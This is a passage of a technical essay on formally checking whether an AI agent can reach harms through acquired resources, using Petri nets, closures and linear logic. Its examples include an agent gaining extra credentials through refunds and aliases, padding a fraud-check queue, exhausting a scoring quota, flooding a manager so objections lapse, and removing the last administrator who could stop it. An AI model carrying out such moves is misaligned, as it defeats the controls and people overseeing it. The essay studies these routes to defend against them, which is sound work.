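The key variant is a small model of a problem that Zhu and Wang (2026) study in general in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*. An agent that buys or signs up for something may gain new *authority*, meaning the ability to do things it couldn't do before. Existing controls can check the price, the payment and the agent's permission to place the order, but these checks don't determine what the delivered item will let the agent do. In one of their examples, a task is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment and delivery are in order, but the machine comes with an administrator credential and access to outside networks.

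Refunds are a second way for an agent to accumulate authority despite a budget. Suppose a policy allows the agent one active credential at a time. The agent buys one, gets a refund, and buys another. It has stayed within its budget but now has two credentials. Zhu and Wang prove that in their system a refund never changes what counts as active authority. The old credential still counts toward the limit until there is reliable evidence that nobody can use it any more or the system permanently blocks it.

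A spending limit doesn't restrict free sign-ups. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers under a policy that allows one. In a Petri net, free enrolment is a transition that takes no money, so it can fire at any balance and as often as the agent likes. Zhu and Wang prove that for any spending limit, there is a policy that an agent can break through a series of free acquisitions while staying within the limit. The proof needs only an example like this one, but it shows that a spending limit can't replace a limit on what the agent holds.

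A net can include limits of both kinds, because permission to hold something can be a consumable. In the key variant, the analyst can add a place called "slot" with one token, which the agent uses up by either renting the server or opening the account. The refund returns the money but not the slot, so the agent can do only one of them and the leak is unreachable again. If the refund also returned the slot, the leak would again be reachable. Zhu and Wang have a similar rule, under which an agent may hold either the ability to read sensitive data or the ability to publish outside the organisation, but not both. They can also restrict purposes, recipients and kinds of data, which would take many more places in an ordinary Petri net.

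Their system enforces such rules while the agent is running. Anything the agent acquires first goes into a vault that the agent can't open. A program called a resolver queries the provider to find out what the item can actually do. The system then checks the item together with everything else active under the same controller, regardless of which aliases the agent has used. If the combination is allowed, the agent gets a reference to the item but never the raw credential, and each later use needs a new single-use permit.

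Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 60 recorded sequences of events covering paid services, service quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. The system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six deliberately narrow checks, such as one that saw only the amount paid, accepted all 60, but Zhu and Wang built the sequences to pass these checks, so the result doesn't show how often real controls fail. In another test, they connected parts of the Codex and Gemini command-line tools to containers on a local machine. Both harmless runs finished, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts started a container without permission. The median time for a complete sequence was about 2 milliseconds, excluding network and disk time.

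These results show that the program follows its rules on the cases its designers thought of. No language model chose the actions, and there were no real payments or cloud providers. The proofs assume that every acquisition and use goes through the system, and that the resolver never understates what an item can do. An agent with an open command line and its own network connection could violate the first assumption.

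### Sorting mistakes and their effects

Esparza proves that a sequence of transitions that can fire from some marking can also fire if extra tokens of any kind are added, just as extra money never takes away an option. So giving the agent too many tokens can cause false alarms but can't hide a harm, as long as no rule requires a place to be empty. Removing tokens that the real agent would keep can hide a harm.

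| Mistake | Error it can cause |
|---|---|
| A reusable login is consumed | missed harm |
| A single-use approval is persistent | false alarm |
| An approval is single-use in the model, but the issuer replaces it on request | missed harm |
| A daily quota is a single total for a run of several days | missed harm |
| All the daily quotas are available at the start | false alarm |
| Jobs that can run side by side each subtract from the same clock time | missed harm |
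| A refund removes a key that the agent really keeps | missed harm |
| The model leaves out a refund or a source of income | missed harm |
| An item that expires lasts for ever | false alarm |

Analysts also need to measure how much of a resource each action uses up, because an overestimate can hide a harm and an underestimate can cause a false alarm.

A less obvious mistake is to model a payment as one step when the real system uses two. A transition checks for its tokens and removes them in one step, but a real payment system might check the balance first and subtract the price later. If the agent in the original example orders the server and the account at the same time, both checks may show a balance of 10 units. Both orders would then go through, making the leak possible. Xu and colleagues list the same failure for approvals, where several programs pass the check before any of them has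 recorded a use. The analyst should find out whether the provider checks and subtracts in one step. If it doesn't, the model needs to allow the overdraft.

When it is unclear whether a resource is consumable or persistent, treating it as persistent is usually safer. The analyst can also run the model both ways, and if the verdict is the same, the doubt doesn't matter. In the original example, the leak would be unreachable even if the approval were reusable, because the agent could export the data repeatedly and still be unable to pay for both the server and the account. That verdict depends on treating money as consumable, so the analyst should check the balance, the prices and any way to get money back most carefully.

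## When counting resources removes a harm

The office agent's leak was a false alarm. The closure can't make the opposite error, missing a harm that the net can produce, as long as the harm is the presence of something, such as a leaked file, rather than something running out. Following real purchases step by step showed why, and this can also be proved without following individual runs.

### Nothing appears from outside the closure

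Places outside the closure start empty, because the closure contains everything the agent starts with. Any transition that puts a token into one of these places must have at least one input outside the closure, because if all its inputs were inside, its output would be too. It therefore can't fire until some place outside the closure already holds a token. No such transition can fire first, so these places stay empty in every run.

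Esparza calls a set of places like this a *siphon*. Every transition that adds a token to a siphon also takes one from it, so an empty siphon stays empty. To find the largest empty siphon, Esparza starts with all the empty places and removes any place that a transition can fill without taking a token from a place still in the set. The removed places and the places that had tokens at the start make up the closure.

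Counting can therefore only remove such harms from the closure's list, provided both models have the same rules. If the analyst discovers a free trial while building the net, the rule for it belongs in the closure too.

### Enough copies of everything

Suppose the office agent starts with two copies of its original resources: 20 units of money, two approvals and two logins. It can then pay 12 units for the server and the account, export the data and leak it. In general, an item is in the set closure exactly when, for some whole number $k$, the agent can get it from $k$ copies of its original resources.

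Half of this follows from the siphon argument. Extra copies don't change which places start empty, so the closure stays the same, and no number of copies can produce anything outside it.

The other half goes by induction along the derivation. An item that the agent starts with needs one copy. For any other item $p$, take the rule that derives it, and say that this rule needs $w_1$ of item $s_1$, $w_2$ of item $s_2$ and so on up to $s_j$. These inputs come earlier in the derivation, so we may assume that the agent can get one of each from $k_1, k_2, \dots, k_j$ copies. Extra tokens never block a run, so the agent can carry out these runs one after another, each with its own copies, while the rest lie idle. It then has all the inputs and can fire the rule, which gives

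$$k(p) \le w_1 k_1 + w_2 k_2 + \dots + w_j k_j$$

The derivation is finite, so every item in the closure gets a finite number.

This number can be higher than necessary. For the leak it is 14 copies: 6 for the price of the server, 6 for the account and 2 for the data. Two copies are enough, because one copy already contains ten units of money.

The closure shows what the agent could do if it had as many copies as it needed of each resource it has. It doesn't add resources the agent lacks, so if the agent starts with no approval and no rule provides one, the closure correctly leaves out the data and the leak.

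The closure can mark an outcome as reachable even if it requires a budget that nobody would ever give an agent. Suppose a loyalty scheme has vouchers of grades 0 to 10, and the agent can trade two vouchers of one grade for one of the next. The agent starts with a single grade-0 voucher. Ten rules describe the scheme, and the closure contains the grade-10 voucher after ten rounds. If a grade-$i$ voucher is valued at $2^i$, trades never change the total value. A grade-10 voucher is worth 1,024, so the agent needs 1,024 grade-0 vouchers and 1,023 trades to get one. With twenty rules, it would need more than a million vouchers. Computing the smallest sufficient budget is harder than computing the closure.

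### When the verdicts agree

The closure correctly includes a harm whenever the agent can obtain enough resources to cover what some derivation of that harm uses up. Three common situations meet this condition.

One is that everything is persistent, like the password in the configuration file. The only exception is a rule that requires two of something when the agent has only one.

A harm also remains after resources are counted if the agent's budget is ample. The analyst can test for this by replaying the closure's derivation and subtracting what each step uses up. The derivation of the leak uses up 12 units of money and one approval, so an agent that has both can carry it out, and the analyst doesn't have to search through markings. If two later steps each use up the same product, the replay has to make it twice, which is how ten voucher rules turn into 1,023 trades.

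A failed replay is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the harm may still be reachable another way. When the office agent could work for an hour, the closure's derivation of the leak left out that work because money never ran out. Replayed with subtraction, the derivation stops 2 units short, although the agent can reach the leak by working first.

The verdicts also agree if the agent has a source of net income for every consumable that would otherwise run short. Such a source is a sequence of transitions that leaves the agent with more of that consumable and no less of anything else, so the agent can repeat it indefinitely. Unlimited paid work can be a source of money, and renting and returning the server in the key variant is a source of keys. Work that earns 2 units an hour on a machine that costs 3 units an hour doesn't count, because the agent loses money by doing it.

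Earning more of one resource doesn't make up for a shortage of another. With unlimited work, the office agent can leak one export, because that takes one approval and the agent has one. It can't cause a harm that needs two separate exports, however much money it earns, unless it can buy approvals or the issuer replaces them on request.

### When they differ

The closure and the net give different verdicts when every way to the harm uses up more of some resource than the agent can get. In the smallest case, two actions need the same token. Suppose the office agent has one approval, which it can spend on either exporting data or adding an outside address to the mailing list, and the harm needs both. The closure lets the agent do both with the same approval, while the net lets it do only one. The same conflict arises with more tokens when a fixed budget is too small, such as 10 units of money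 for purchases that cost 12.

A closure that ignores amounts also produces a false alarm when a single price exceeds the balance. Including a fact such as "at least 6 units" prevents this.

Suppose a bank opens accounts for free, but only for customers who can show a balance of 12 units when they apply. An agent with 10 units can never open an account, even though opening one uses nothing up.

### Proving a harm unreachable with a conservation law

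Listing the six markings settled the office agent's case, but such lists grow quickly. With 1,000 approvals instead of one, the same net has 3,003 markings. The shorter proof, which uses the combined value of the agent's money and purchases, is an example of a general method.

A *place invariant* assigns a weight $I(p)$ to each place so that no transition changes the weighted total of tokens. For every transition $t$, the inputs and outputs must have the same weight:

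$$\sum_p I(p)\,W(p,t) = \sum_p I(p)\,W(t,p)$$

If this holds for each transition, the total is the same at every marking the agent can reach. Esparza proves this for nets that move one token at a time along each arrow, and the same proof works when arrows move more than one.

For the office agent, the analyst can weight each unit of money at 1, the server and the account at 6 each and the leak at 12. Everything else gets 0. The law is then

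$$\text{money} + 6\,\text{server} + 6\,\text{account} + 12\,\text{leak} = 10$$

Every transition preserves the total weight. Renting exchanges 6 units of money for a server that weighs 6, and opening the account exchanges 6 units for an account that weighs 6. The export involves only items of weight 0. The leak transition replaces a server and an account, which together weigh 12, with a leak that weighs 12. Since no place can hold a negative number of tokens, any marking with a leak would have a total weight of at least 12. The total is always 10, so no order of steps produces a leak.

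A reviewer can check these four lines without trusting the program that found the weights. The lines also stay the same when the starting amounts change. With 1,000 approvals the proof is no longer than before, and changing the balance changes only the right-hand side, so the leak is unreachable for every balance below 12.

Paid work is easy to include. An hour that earns 2 units gets weight 2, so with $h$ hours available the total is $10 + 2h$. One hour raises the total to 12, and the law then no longer rules out the leak. This doesn't prove that the leak is possible, but the run in which the agent works first shows that one hour is enough. Two leaks would weigh 24 and so need seven hours.

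The key variant is a harder test. The agent gets a server and a key for 6 units, can return the server for a refund and needs only the key for the leak. Say the refund is $r$ units. The refund turns the server into $r$ units of money, so the server has to weigh $r$, which leaves $6 - r$ for the key. The leak uses up only the account, so it weighs 6:

$$\text{money} + r\,\text{server} + (6-r)\,\text{key} + 6\,\text{account} + 6\,\text{leak} = 10$$

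After a leak the agent still has a key, so the total is at least $6 + (6 - r)$, or $12 - r$. If the refund $r$ is below 2 units, this total exceeds 10, so the leak is impossible. If the refund is 2 units or more, the proof fails, as it should, because the agent then has enough units for the account. With a full refund the key has zero weight, meaning the agent gets it for free.

For safety proofs, a total that can fall but never rise works just as well, so fees and losses cause no trouble.

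Not every unreachable harm has a proof of this kind. The bank that requires 12 units takes them and returns them, so they cancel in every weighted total, and the account seems to be created without using any units. The analyst must also observe that the balance never exceeds 10, so the transition can never fire. Esparza's proof for Peterson's algorithm, which keeps two programs from using a shared resource at the same time, similarly needs two sets of places that can never become empty, in addition to three invariants.

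### The same shortcut in automated planning

Automated planning is the branch of AI in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts it adds, and a list of facts it deletes. Planners have long used a shortcut called the *delete relaxation*, which ignores all the deletions and so reduces the problem to a set closure. A planner typically finds a plan for this easier problem and uses the plan's length to estimate how far away the goal is in the original problem.

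Hoffmann (2011), in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, states the planning version of the siphon result, which is that every real plan is also a relaxed plan, so if there is no relaxed plan, there is no real plan. Hoffmann then extends the relaxation to numbers by keeping increases and ignoring decreases. The extended relaxation rules out more than the closure but less than the net. An agent with 5 units can't buy an item priced at 6, but an agent with 10 can still buy both items. And if an hour's work pays 2 units, the hour is never used up, so the balance climbs to 12, 14, 16 and eventually past any price.

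*A Hybrid LP–RPG Heuristic for Modelling Numeric Resource Flows in Planning* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2014) describes a stranger effect, in which moving a resource appears to create more of it. Suppose there is one unit of timber next to a cart and the goal is to have two units there. The relaxed plan is to load the timber onto the cart and unload it again. Loading doesn't reduce the pile and unloading adds to it, so the count rises to two. In the same way, an agent with two wallets would seem to get richer by moving the same money back and forth.

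Their remedy is one balance equation for each resource. The final amount equals the starting amount plus the change from each action, multiplied by the number of times the action happens, and must stay within the resource's limits. For the office agent, a leak requires at least one rental and one new account, which leaves $10 - 6 - 6 = -2$ units of money, so the leak is impossible. The equations ignore the order of the actions. Esparza's notes contain the same equations for Petri nets, a proof that every reachable marking satisfies them, and examples of unreachable markings that also satisfy them.

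The closure and the balance equations leave out different things, so it helps to use both. If the office agent had no login, the equations would still allow the export, because the export returns the login and the two entries cancel. The closure would rule the export out. Schedulers combine relaxations in a similar way. *Petri Net Induced Heuristic Search for Resource Constrained Scheduling* (2026) computes one lower bound on the remaining time by ignoring resource limits and another by ignoring the order of the tasks, then takes the larger of the two.

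### How far the relaxation misleads

The best evidence on false alarms comes from Hoffmann's *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (2011), which covers 30 standard planning domains, including all those from the first four international competitions. Hoffmann proved that in 24 of them, whenever the relaxation finds a plan from some state, a real plan also exists. However, this result covers only tasks that have a solution to begin with, whereas an analyst hopes that the harm is unreachable, which would make the task unsolvable.

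Other work compares the length of plans. Betz and Helmert, in *Planning with h+ in Theory and Practice*, calculated the shortest relaxed plan for a range of tasks and set it beside the shortest real one. These are some of their larger gaps and smaller ones:

| Domain | Shortest relaxed plan | Shortest real plan |
|---|---|---|
| Miconic (a lift carrying passengers) | 99 | 99 |
| Logistics (parcels, trucks and planes) | 41 | 44 |
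| Gripper (a robot carrying balls) | 33 | 47 |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 16 | 30 |

In Gripper, a robot with two hands has to carry 16 balls to the next room. Picking up and putting down the balls takes 32 steps, and the robot walks between the rooms 15 times. In the relaxation, it walks once and is then in both rooms, and its hands never fill up. The relaxed plan is too short, but the verdict that the robot can move all the balls is still correct, so a large error in length doesn't always mean a false alarm.

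The delete relaxation is a poor guide when supplies are tight. In *Resource-Constrained Planning*, Nakhost, Hoffmann and Müller built 450 tasks with fuel, energy or money that the planner couldn't replenish. They controlled a ratio $C$, which for a single resource is the supply divided by the smallest amount that any plan needs. Planners that relied on the delete relaxation did well when supplies were plentiful but declined dramatically as $C$ approached 1. They write that relaxed plans are "fundamentally unsuited for reasoning about resource consumption". The balance equations weren't enough to fix this, since a later version of the planner by Coles and colleagues solved none of the tasks with energy.

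All 450 tasks were solvable, however, so the relaxation correctly classified each whole task as solvable. The planners failed because they wasted fuel or money early on, which the relaxation did not flag. False alarms about a whole task occur only when $C < 1$, and the study has no such tasks. The office agent has 10 units and the harm needs 12, so its $C$ is about 0.83.

Planning research has paid less attention to that region. Hoffmann, Kissmann and Torralba, in *"Distance"? Who Cares?*, remark that researchers had always treated the ability to detect unsolvable states as a by-product. That has changed somewhat. In a 2016 unsolvability competition, all three versions of the Aidos planner proved more tasks unsolvable than any other entrant, according to *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020).

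Some methods fall between the closure and full counting. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* reports that planners based on $h^m$, a technique that tracks which groups of $m$ facts can be true together, are among the better ones at spotting unsolvable tasks. Tracking pairs shows that the office agent can never have a server and 10 units of money at once, so it can't go on to buy the account, and the false alarm disappears. But if the agent has 17 units and the harm needs three purchases of 6 units each, tracking pairs still produces a false alarm, because the agent can afford any two of the purchases but not all three.

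### Whether the closure is enough

Spera proves that a plan for a goal exists if and only if the goal is in the closure. This is correct for persistent capabilities. When resources can run out, a goal with a plan is still always in the closure, but a goal in the closure may have no plan. The direction that still holds matters most for safety, because a harm outside the closure stays ruled out whatever the prices are and however much money someone later adds to the account. The analyst needs no figures to reach this verdict. Closure is therefore enough for a team that can tolerate false alarms about harms that the available resources don't allow.

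The objection is that, under set closure, an agent with money and access to a marketplace can own everything for sale at the same time. If that puts nearly every harm on the list, the list doesn't help in deciding what to guard against.

How much counting resources helps depends on how many purchases a harm requires. Suppose there are 100 services at 6 units each, and the agent has 10 units. If each service enables one harm by itself, all 100 harms are reachable and counting removes none. If each pair of services enables one harm instead, set closure flags all 4,950 harms and counting removes them all. With 12 units, the agent could buy any pair, so all 4,950 would be reachable.

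I think the objection is right about such agents, but it justifies adding counting to the closure, not replacing it. The harms that the closure rules out need no more work. For the others, replaying the derivation while subtracting the resources each step uses confirms the harms that the agent has enough resources to cause, and a conservation law may rule out many of the rest. Only the remaining harms require a search through markings. In the marketplace, though, a difference of 2 units changes 4,950 verdicts, so the analyst should report the threshold along with the verdict, stating that the harm is unreachable as long as the agent can't get more than 11 units.

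## Harms of running out, expiry and revocation

Some harms happen because something is missing, and set closure can miss those even if all its rules are correct.

A bank's fraud team might be able to check 40 payments a day, with any payment still waiting at closing time released so that customers don't suffer from the backlog. If 55 payments arrive one day, 15 go out unchecked. An agent can also cause this on purpose. If the team checks payments in order and 30 ordinary ones have already arrived that day, the agent can submit 10 harmless payments and then a fraudulent one, which will be 41st in line and released unchecked.

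An analyst who works with reusable facts might write three rules:

- payment + checker available → checked payment
- checked payment → normal release
- payment + no checker available → unchecked release

"Checker available" is in the starting set and stays there. No rule produces "no checker available", so the last rule never fires, however many payments arrive, and the closure does not contain the harm.

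In a Petri net, the analyst puts 55 tokens in a place for waiting payments and 40 in a place for remaining checks:

- check: 1 payment + 1 check → 1 checked payment
- release at closing: 1 payment → 1 unchecked release, but only if no checks remain

After 40 checks, 15 payments are still waiting and no checks remain, so the unchecked release can fire 15 times. The net has only 56 markings. It doesn't need a clock if the team never stops early, because once the checks are gone nobody can check another payment that day. Remaining checks and checked payments always add up to 40. By this conservation law, 40 payments have been checked when no checks remain, so an unchecked release first becomes possible with 41 payments.

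Overestimating the agent's money can only cause false alarms, but overestimating the team's capacity can hide the harm, since a model that assumes 60 checks will contain no unchecked release. The analyst should therefore round the agent's resources up and the safeguards' resources down. This doesn't work for resources that serve both the agent and the safeguards. Suppose one account pays for the agent's servers, at 6 units each, and for a monitoring service that shuts down when the balance reaches zero. With 6 units the agent can buy a server and run it unmonitored, but with 5 it can't buy the server, and with 7 it can't empty the account. Rounding in either direction can miss the harm, so the analyst has to try every plausible balance.

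### Other safeguards that can lapse

If an outside fraud-scoring service allows 1,000 calls a month, and the payment system skips scoring when the service refuses a call, an agent can turn off scoring for the rest of the month by making 1,000 pointless calls. An agent can exploit a deadline in a similar way. If a transfer goes through unless a manager objects within 24 hours, the agent might send the manager 200 other requests that day so that the manager doesn't object in time.

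Expiry can remove a safeguard without any action by the agent. If the backup system's login expires on Friday, a file that the agent deletes on Saturday may be lost permanently, but in a model where the login never expires, every deletion is recoverable. An agent can also cause a revocation itself, for example by using administrator rights to remove the last person who could switch it off. In a Petri net, each of the four harms depends on a transition that fires when a place is empty, namely the place for remaining calls, objections, valid logins or administrators.

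### Why presence rules can't express absence

Set closure is monotone, so every subset of a safe set is safe, as Spera notes. This fails for the bank, where a payment is safe with an available checker but unsafe alone. No set of closure rules over these two facts can capture both cases, because any rules that derive the harm from the payment alone also derive it from the payment and the checker.

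Updating the model after a tool is lost doesn't reveal new harms that the loss makes possible. Spera proves that deleting a rule can only shrink the closure, and describes how goals that rely on a lost tool are removed automatically when the program recomputes it. That is right for the agent's own tools. But if the fraud team loses a tool, a new harm should appear, and the recomputed closure won't contain it.

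Stratified negation, an extension of Datalog, allows "not". It evaluates "not X" only after it has finished deriving everything that could lead to X. Spera uses it to define "safe" as "forbidden was not derived". For the bank, though, "not checker available" would mean that no checker is available at any time. One is available in the morning, so the condition is false for the whole day.

### Assuming that anything can be missing

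A simple repair is to delete every condition that requires something to be absent. The bank's last rule becomes "payment → unchecked release", which applies immediately. The closure is an over-approximation again, because every real step is still possible in the model. However, it now raises a false alarm on every quiet day, even one with only 30 payments. If a company has a dozen safeguards that let things through when they fail, the repaired closure treats them all as if they could fail at the same time.

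A finer repair comes from automated planning. Hoffmann points out that ignoring deletions simplifies a planning task because its preconditions and goals are all positive, so planners must first convert any negative ones to positive. The program in *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) does this by adding a fact for each negated fact. The analyst can likewise add a fact called "no checker left" and let the rule for checking a payment produce it, since any check might be the last. The closure then contains both "checker available" and "no checker left". These can't both be true at the same moment, but including both leaves both possibilities open.

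This version raises fewer alarms because a safeguard that nothing can use up or remove, such as a filter with no usage limit, never goes missing in the model. However, the analyst must list every way a safeguard can disappear, including outages, expiry and use by other people. Omitting one can again cause a missed harm, so deleting the condition is safer when the analyst is unsure the list is complete. Conditions that never change need no repair. The Datalog planner in *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) keeps negative preconditions for facts whose truth value is fixed and excludes all other negative preconditions from its relaxed rules, because they would break monotonicity.

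### Tests for zero

To distinguish 40 payments from 41, the model has to test whether a place is empty. *On Petri Nets with Hierarchical Special Arcs* (Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) defines an *inhibitor arc* as a link from a place to a transition that lets the transition fire only if the place has no tokens. An inhibitor arc can therefore express the condition "only if no checks remain".

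The bank can avoid testing directly for zero remaining checks. Suppose each check also puts a token in a place for used checks. "No checks remain" then means the same as "40 checks used", and the release can test for those 40 tokens just as the data export tests for a login. This works for any place with a known maximum, which covers most quotas, shifts and seat limits. Difficulties arise with amounts that can grow without limit, such as an account that the agent can keep topping up.

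With two inhibitor arcs on such places, coverability and exact reachability both become undecidable, because the net can now simulate a two-counter machine. This machine can only add one to a counter, subtract one, and jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, but it can carry out any computation. A method that always gave the right answer for these nets could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which no method can do.

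Both questions are decidable with only one inhibitor arc. They remain decidable with more arcs if the tests are *nested*, meaning that the places have a fixed order and a test on one place also tests all the places before it. Suppose payments go to a senior team when the junior team has no checks left, and the bank releases them when neither team has any. The transfer tests the junior team and the release tests both, so the tests are nested. If a euro team and a dollar team each release their own payments when their own checks run out, the tests are not nested.

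Guttenberg, Czerwiński and Lasota (2025), in *Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests*, prove that exact reachability with nested tests is Ackermann-complete, as it is for ordinary nets. Their time bound for $d$ counters and $k$ kinds of test is at level $2kd + 2k + 2d + 5$ of a hierarchy of fast-growing functions. Level 2 contains $2^n$, and level 3 contains towers of exponentials. Three counters and one kind of test already give level 19. An analyst can't count on getting an answer just because the problem is decidable.

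Tests at a few fixed moments, such as closing time, are easier to handle. Leroux (2021), in *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive*, explains that testing a program's counters only at the end is equivalent to exact reachability in an ordinary net. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) shows how to move earlier tests to the end with one extra counter.

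Suppose a manager gets a warning whenever a payment is still waiting at closing time, and an agent needs three days without a warning. The queue starts empty. Each payment that joins it adds 3 to an extra counter on Monday, 2 on Tuesday and 1 on Wednesday, and each payment that leaves subtracts that day's number. At closing time on Wednesday, the counter equals the sum of the queue's lengths at the three closing times, so it is zero only if there were no warnings. For example, two payments that join on Monday and leave on Tuesday add 6 and subtract 4, which leaves 2 because two payments were waiting at closing time on Monday.

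### Emptying a place at once

Suppose a card provider cancels all of an agent's virtual cards as soon as one payment looks suspicious. A *reset arc* can model this because it empties a place however many tokens it holds. An ordinary transition removes a fixed number of tokens, so it can cancel 3 cards or 12, but it can't cancel all of them when the number varies. A reset arc can also model a monthly budget whose unspent remainder expires on the first of the month.

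Coverability stays decidable with resets because extra tokens never block a run. An agent with more cards can take the same steps as one with fewer, and a reset leaves both with none. But resets make the problem Ackermann-complete (*Senescent Ground Tree Rewrite Systems*, 2013), whereas it is EXPSPACE-complete for ordinary nets.

Exact reachability is undecidable in general for Petri nets with reset arcs. An exact final marking can show whether a reset removed any tokens, for example if the net keeps a second count of the same tokens that the reset doesn't touch. If the two counts agree at the end, every reset acted on an already empty place, so the resets work as tests for zero. Akshay and colleagues show that exact reachability is still decidable with only one reset arc.

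For most harms coverability is enough, since the analyst wants to know whether the agent can cause at least one leak. But combining mass revocation with a harm of absence can make even coverability undecidable. Akshay and colleagues prove that two reset arcs and one inhibitor arc can be enough to do this, although coverability stays decidable if all the arcs follow a nested order.

A reset arc rules out a harm only if the revocation is part of a step the agent has to take. If "operator cancels the cards" is a separate transition, in some runs the operator never does so, and the agent can still do everything it could before. If the suspicious payment itself triggers the cancellation, every run with that payment loses the cards, so any harm that needs an old card afterwards is unreachable.

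Access often has several layers, as when an account has many keys and each key has opened many sessions. Balasubramanian (2026), in *The Complexity of Nested Reset Counter Systems*, studies counters that contain other counters, so that a reset can remove all of an account's keys together with their sessions. Coverability remains decidable at any fixed depth, but each extra layer moves it into a harder class, starting from Ackermann at depth one. Leaving the sessions open in the model after their keys are removed takes much less computation, and the only errors it can add are false alarms, unless some harm depends on a session having ended.

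### Deadlines and token ages

*Waiting Nets* (Hélouët and Agrawal, 2022) compares several ways of adding time to Petri nets, including two with similar names. In a *timed* Petri net, each token has an age, and a transition accepts only tokens within certain age limits. In a *time* Petri net, each transition has a time window that opens and closes at set times after all its inputs become available. The transition must fire by the time the window closes unless something disables it first.

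| Kind of expiry | Model | Coverability | Exact reachability | Both questions if every place has a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A login stops working at a certain age | timed Petri net | decidable | undecidable | decidable |
| Something must happen by a deadline | time Petri net | undecidable | undecidable | decidable |
| The period starts before the agent has everything it needs | waiting net | undecidable | undecidable | decidable (PSPACE-complete) |
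| The clock can stop and resume | stopwatch Petri net | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

The bank's closing-time release fits the second row, because the release has to happen. A timed Petri net can't force the release, but it can replace the time Petri net if false alarms are acceptable, because removing the obligation only adds runs in which the release comes late or never.

Hélouët and Agrawal give an example that fits the third row, a discount valid for three days from the day a customer receives an advertisement. The discount also needs a coupon, and if that arrives two days later, the customer has one day left. An approval works the same way if its validity period starts when the manager signs it but it reaches the agent later. The last row fits an objection period of eight working hours that pauses overnight. If whole hours are precise enough, the analyst can avoid the stopwatch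 by using eight consumable tokens, one for each hour.

The last column is the most useful for an agent with fixed quotas. David, Jacobsen and colleagues built a checker for nets with a limited number of tokens (*A Forward Reachability Algorithm for Bounded Timed-Arc Petri Nets*, 2012). It handles token ages, inhibitor arcs and limits on the age of tokens in a place.

Token ages can represent both a login that stops working and the harm that follows. A transition can require a token above a certain age, so "the backup login is more than five days old" can be a precondition for permanent data loss. The harm then depends on the presence of an old token rather than the absence of a valid one, and coverability stays decidable. According to *Dense-Timed Petri Nets*, it is also decidable whether a particular token can ever be used again, so an analyst can in principle identify credentials that are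 already dead.

*Universal Safety for Timed Petri Nets is PSPACE-complete* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2018) studies a version of timed Petri nets in which a new token either starts at age zero or inherits the age of one of the tokens that produced it. This choice can change the result of a risk analysis. Suppose a login lasts five days and the agent needs access on day 8. If the agent exchanges the login on day 4 for a session that starts at age zero and also lasts five days, it has access until day 9. If the session inherits the login's age, access ends on day 5.

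Coverability with token ages is, in the worst case, far harder than any Ackermann-complete problem. It is much easier when tokens never have to combine. *Timed Basic Parallel Processes* (Clemente, Hofman and Totzke, 2019) proves that coverability for such nets is PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete with a single clock. But these nets cannot represent a harm that needs both a server and an account.

Abdulla and colleagues use a different simplification that does allow joint inputs. They ask whether a harm is reachable from *some* number of identical starting tokens, all in one place at age zero. As with set closure, an unlimited supply makes consumption irrelevant, so they can replace the net with one that never consumes tokens and tracks only which ages are present. The problem is then PSPACE-complete.

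## Writing the same model in linear logic

An analyst can also write a Petri net as a list of formulas in linear logic. A harm is then reachable if certain formulas have a proof, and the proof shows how the harm comes about.

Ordinary logic has two rules that people use without noticing. *Contraction* allows a proof to use the same assumption repeatedly, and *weakening* allows it to leave an assumption unused. If the assumptions are banknotes, contraction is free copying and weakening is throwing money away. Lincoln, Mitchell and colleagues (1994), in *Decision Problems for Propositional Linear Logic*, derive linear logic by dropping both rules and then restoring them only for items with a special mark. A risk model mostly needs four symbols:

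- $A \otimes B$: the agent has both A and B.
- $A \mathbin{\&} B$: the agent can have A or B, whichever it chooses, but not both.
- $A \multimap B$: the agent can convert A into B, which uses up A.
- $!A$: the agent has as many copies of A as it needs, including none.

The rules for proving the first two show how they differ. Here $\Gamma \vdash A$ means that the items in $\Gamma$, each used exactly once, give A, and whatever is below a line follows from what is above it:

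$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash A \qquad \Delta \vdash B}{\Gamma, \Delta \vdash A \otimes B} \qquad\qquad \frac{\Gamma \vdash A \qquad \Gamma \vdash B}{\Gamma \vdash A \mathbin{\&} B}$$

To prove $A \otimes B$, the agent has to divide its items between the two halves of the proof. To prove $A \mathbin{\&} B$, it can use the same items in both halves, because it will carry out only one of them. If a server and an account take 6 units each, 6 units are enough for "server & account", but "server ⊗ account" requires 12.

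### The office agent as formulas

Each transition of the office agent's net becomes one formula. Writing $\text{money}^6$ for six copies of "money" joined by $\otimes$, the four rules are:

- rent a server: $\text{money}^6 \multimap \text{server}$
- open an account: $\text{money}^6 \multimap \text{account}$
- export data: $\text{approval} \otimes \text{login} \multimap \text{login} \otimes \text{data}$
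- leak: $\text{server} \otimes \text{account} \otimes \text{data} \multimap \text{data} \otimes \text{leak}$

All four rules carry the mark $!$ because the agent may apply them any number of times. The ten units of money, the approval and the login don't carry it. The login remains available after the export because the export returns it, as in the net. Alternatively, the analyst could mark the login with $!$, and the export could then use up a copy without returning it.

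With 12 units of money, the leak has a short proof:

1. Six units give a server.
2. The other six give an account.
3. The approval and the login give the login and the data.
4. The rule for $\otimes$ joins these results, so the agent has all four items together.
5. The leak rule turns the server, the account and the data into the data and a leak.

With 10 units, the proof fails at step 4. Only the leak rule produces a leak, and it needs a server and an account, each of which can be produced by only one rule. The rule for $\otimes$ must therefore divide the ten units into two piles of at least six each, which is impossible because the smaller pile always has at most five. No rule produces money, so no other proof is possible.

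If "money" were marked $!$, each half of the proof could use six copies and the leak would be provable. Set closure raises the false alarm only because it allows contraction on money, which linear logic forbids without the $!$.

### Proofs and runs

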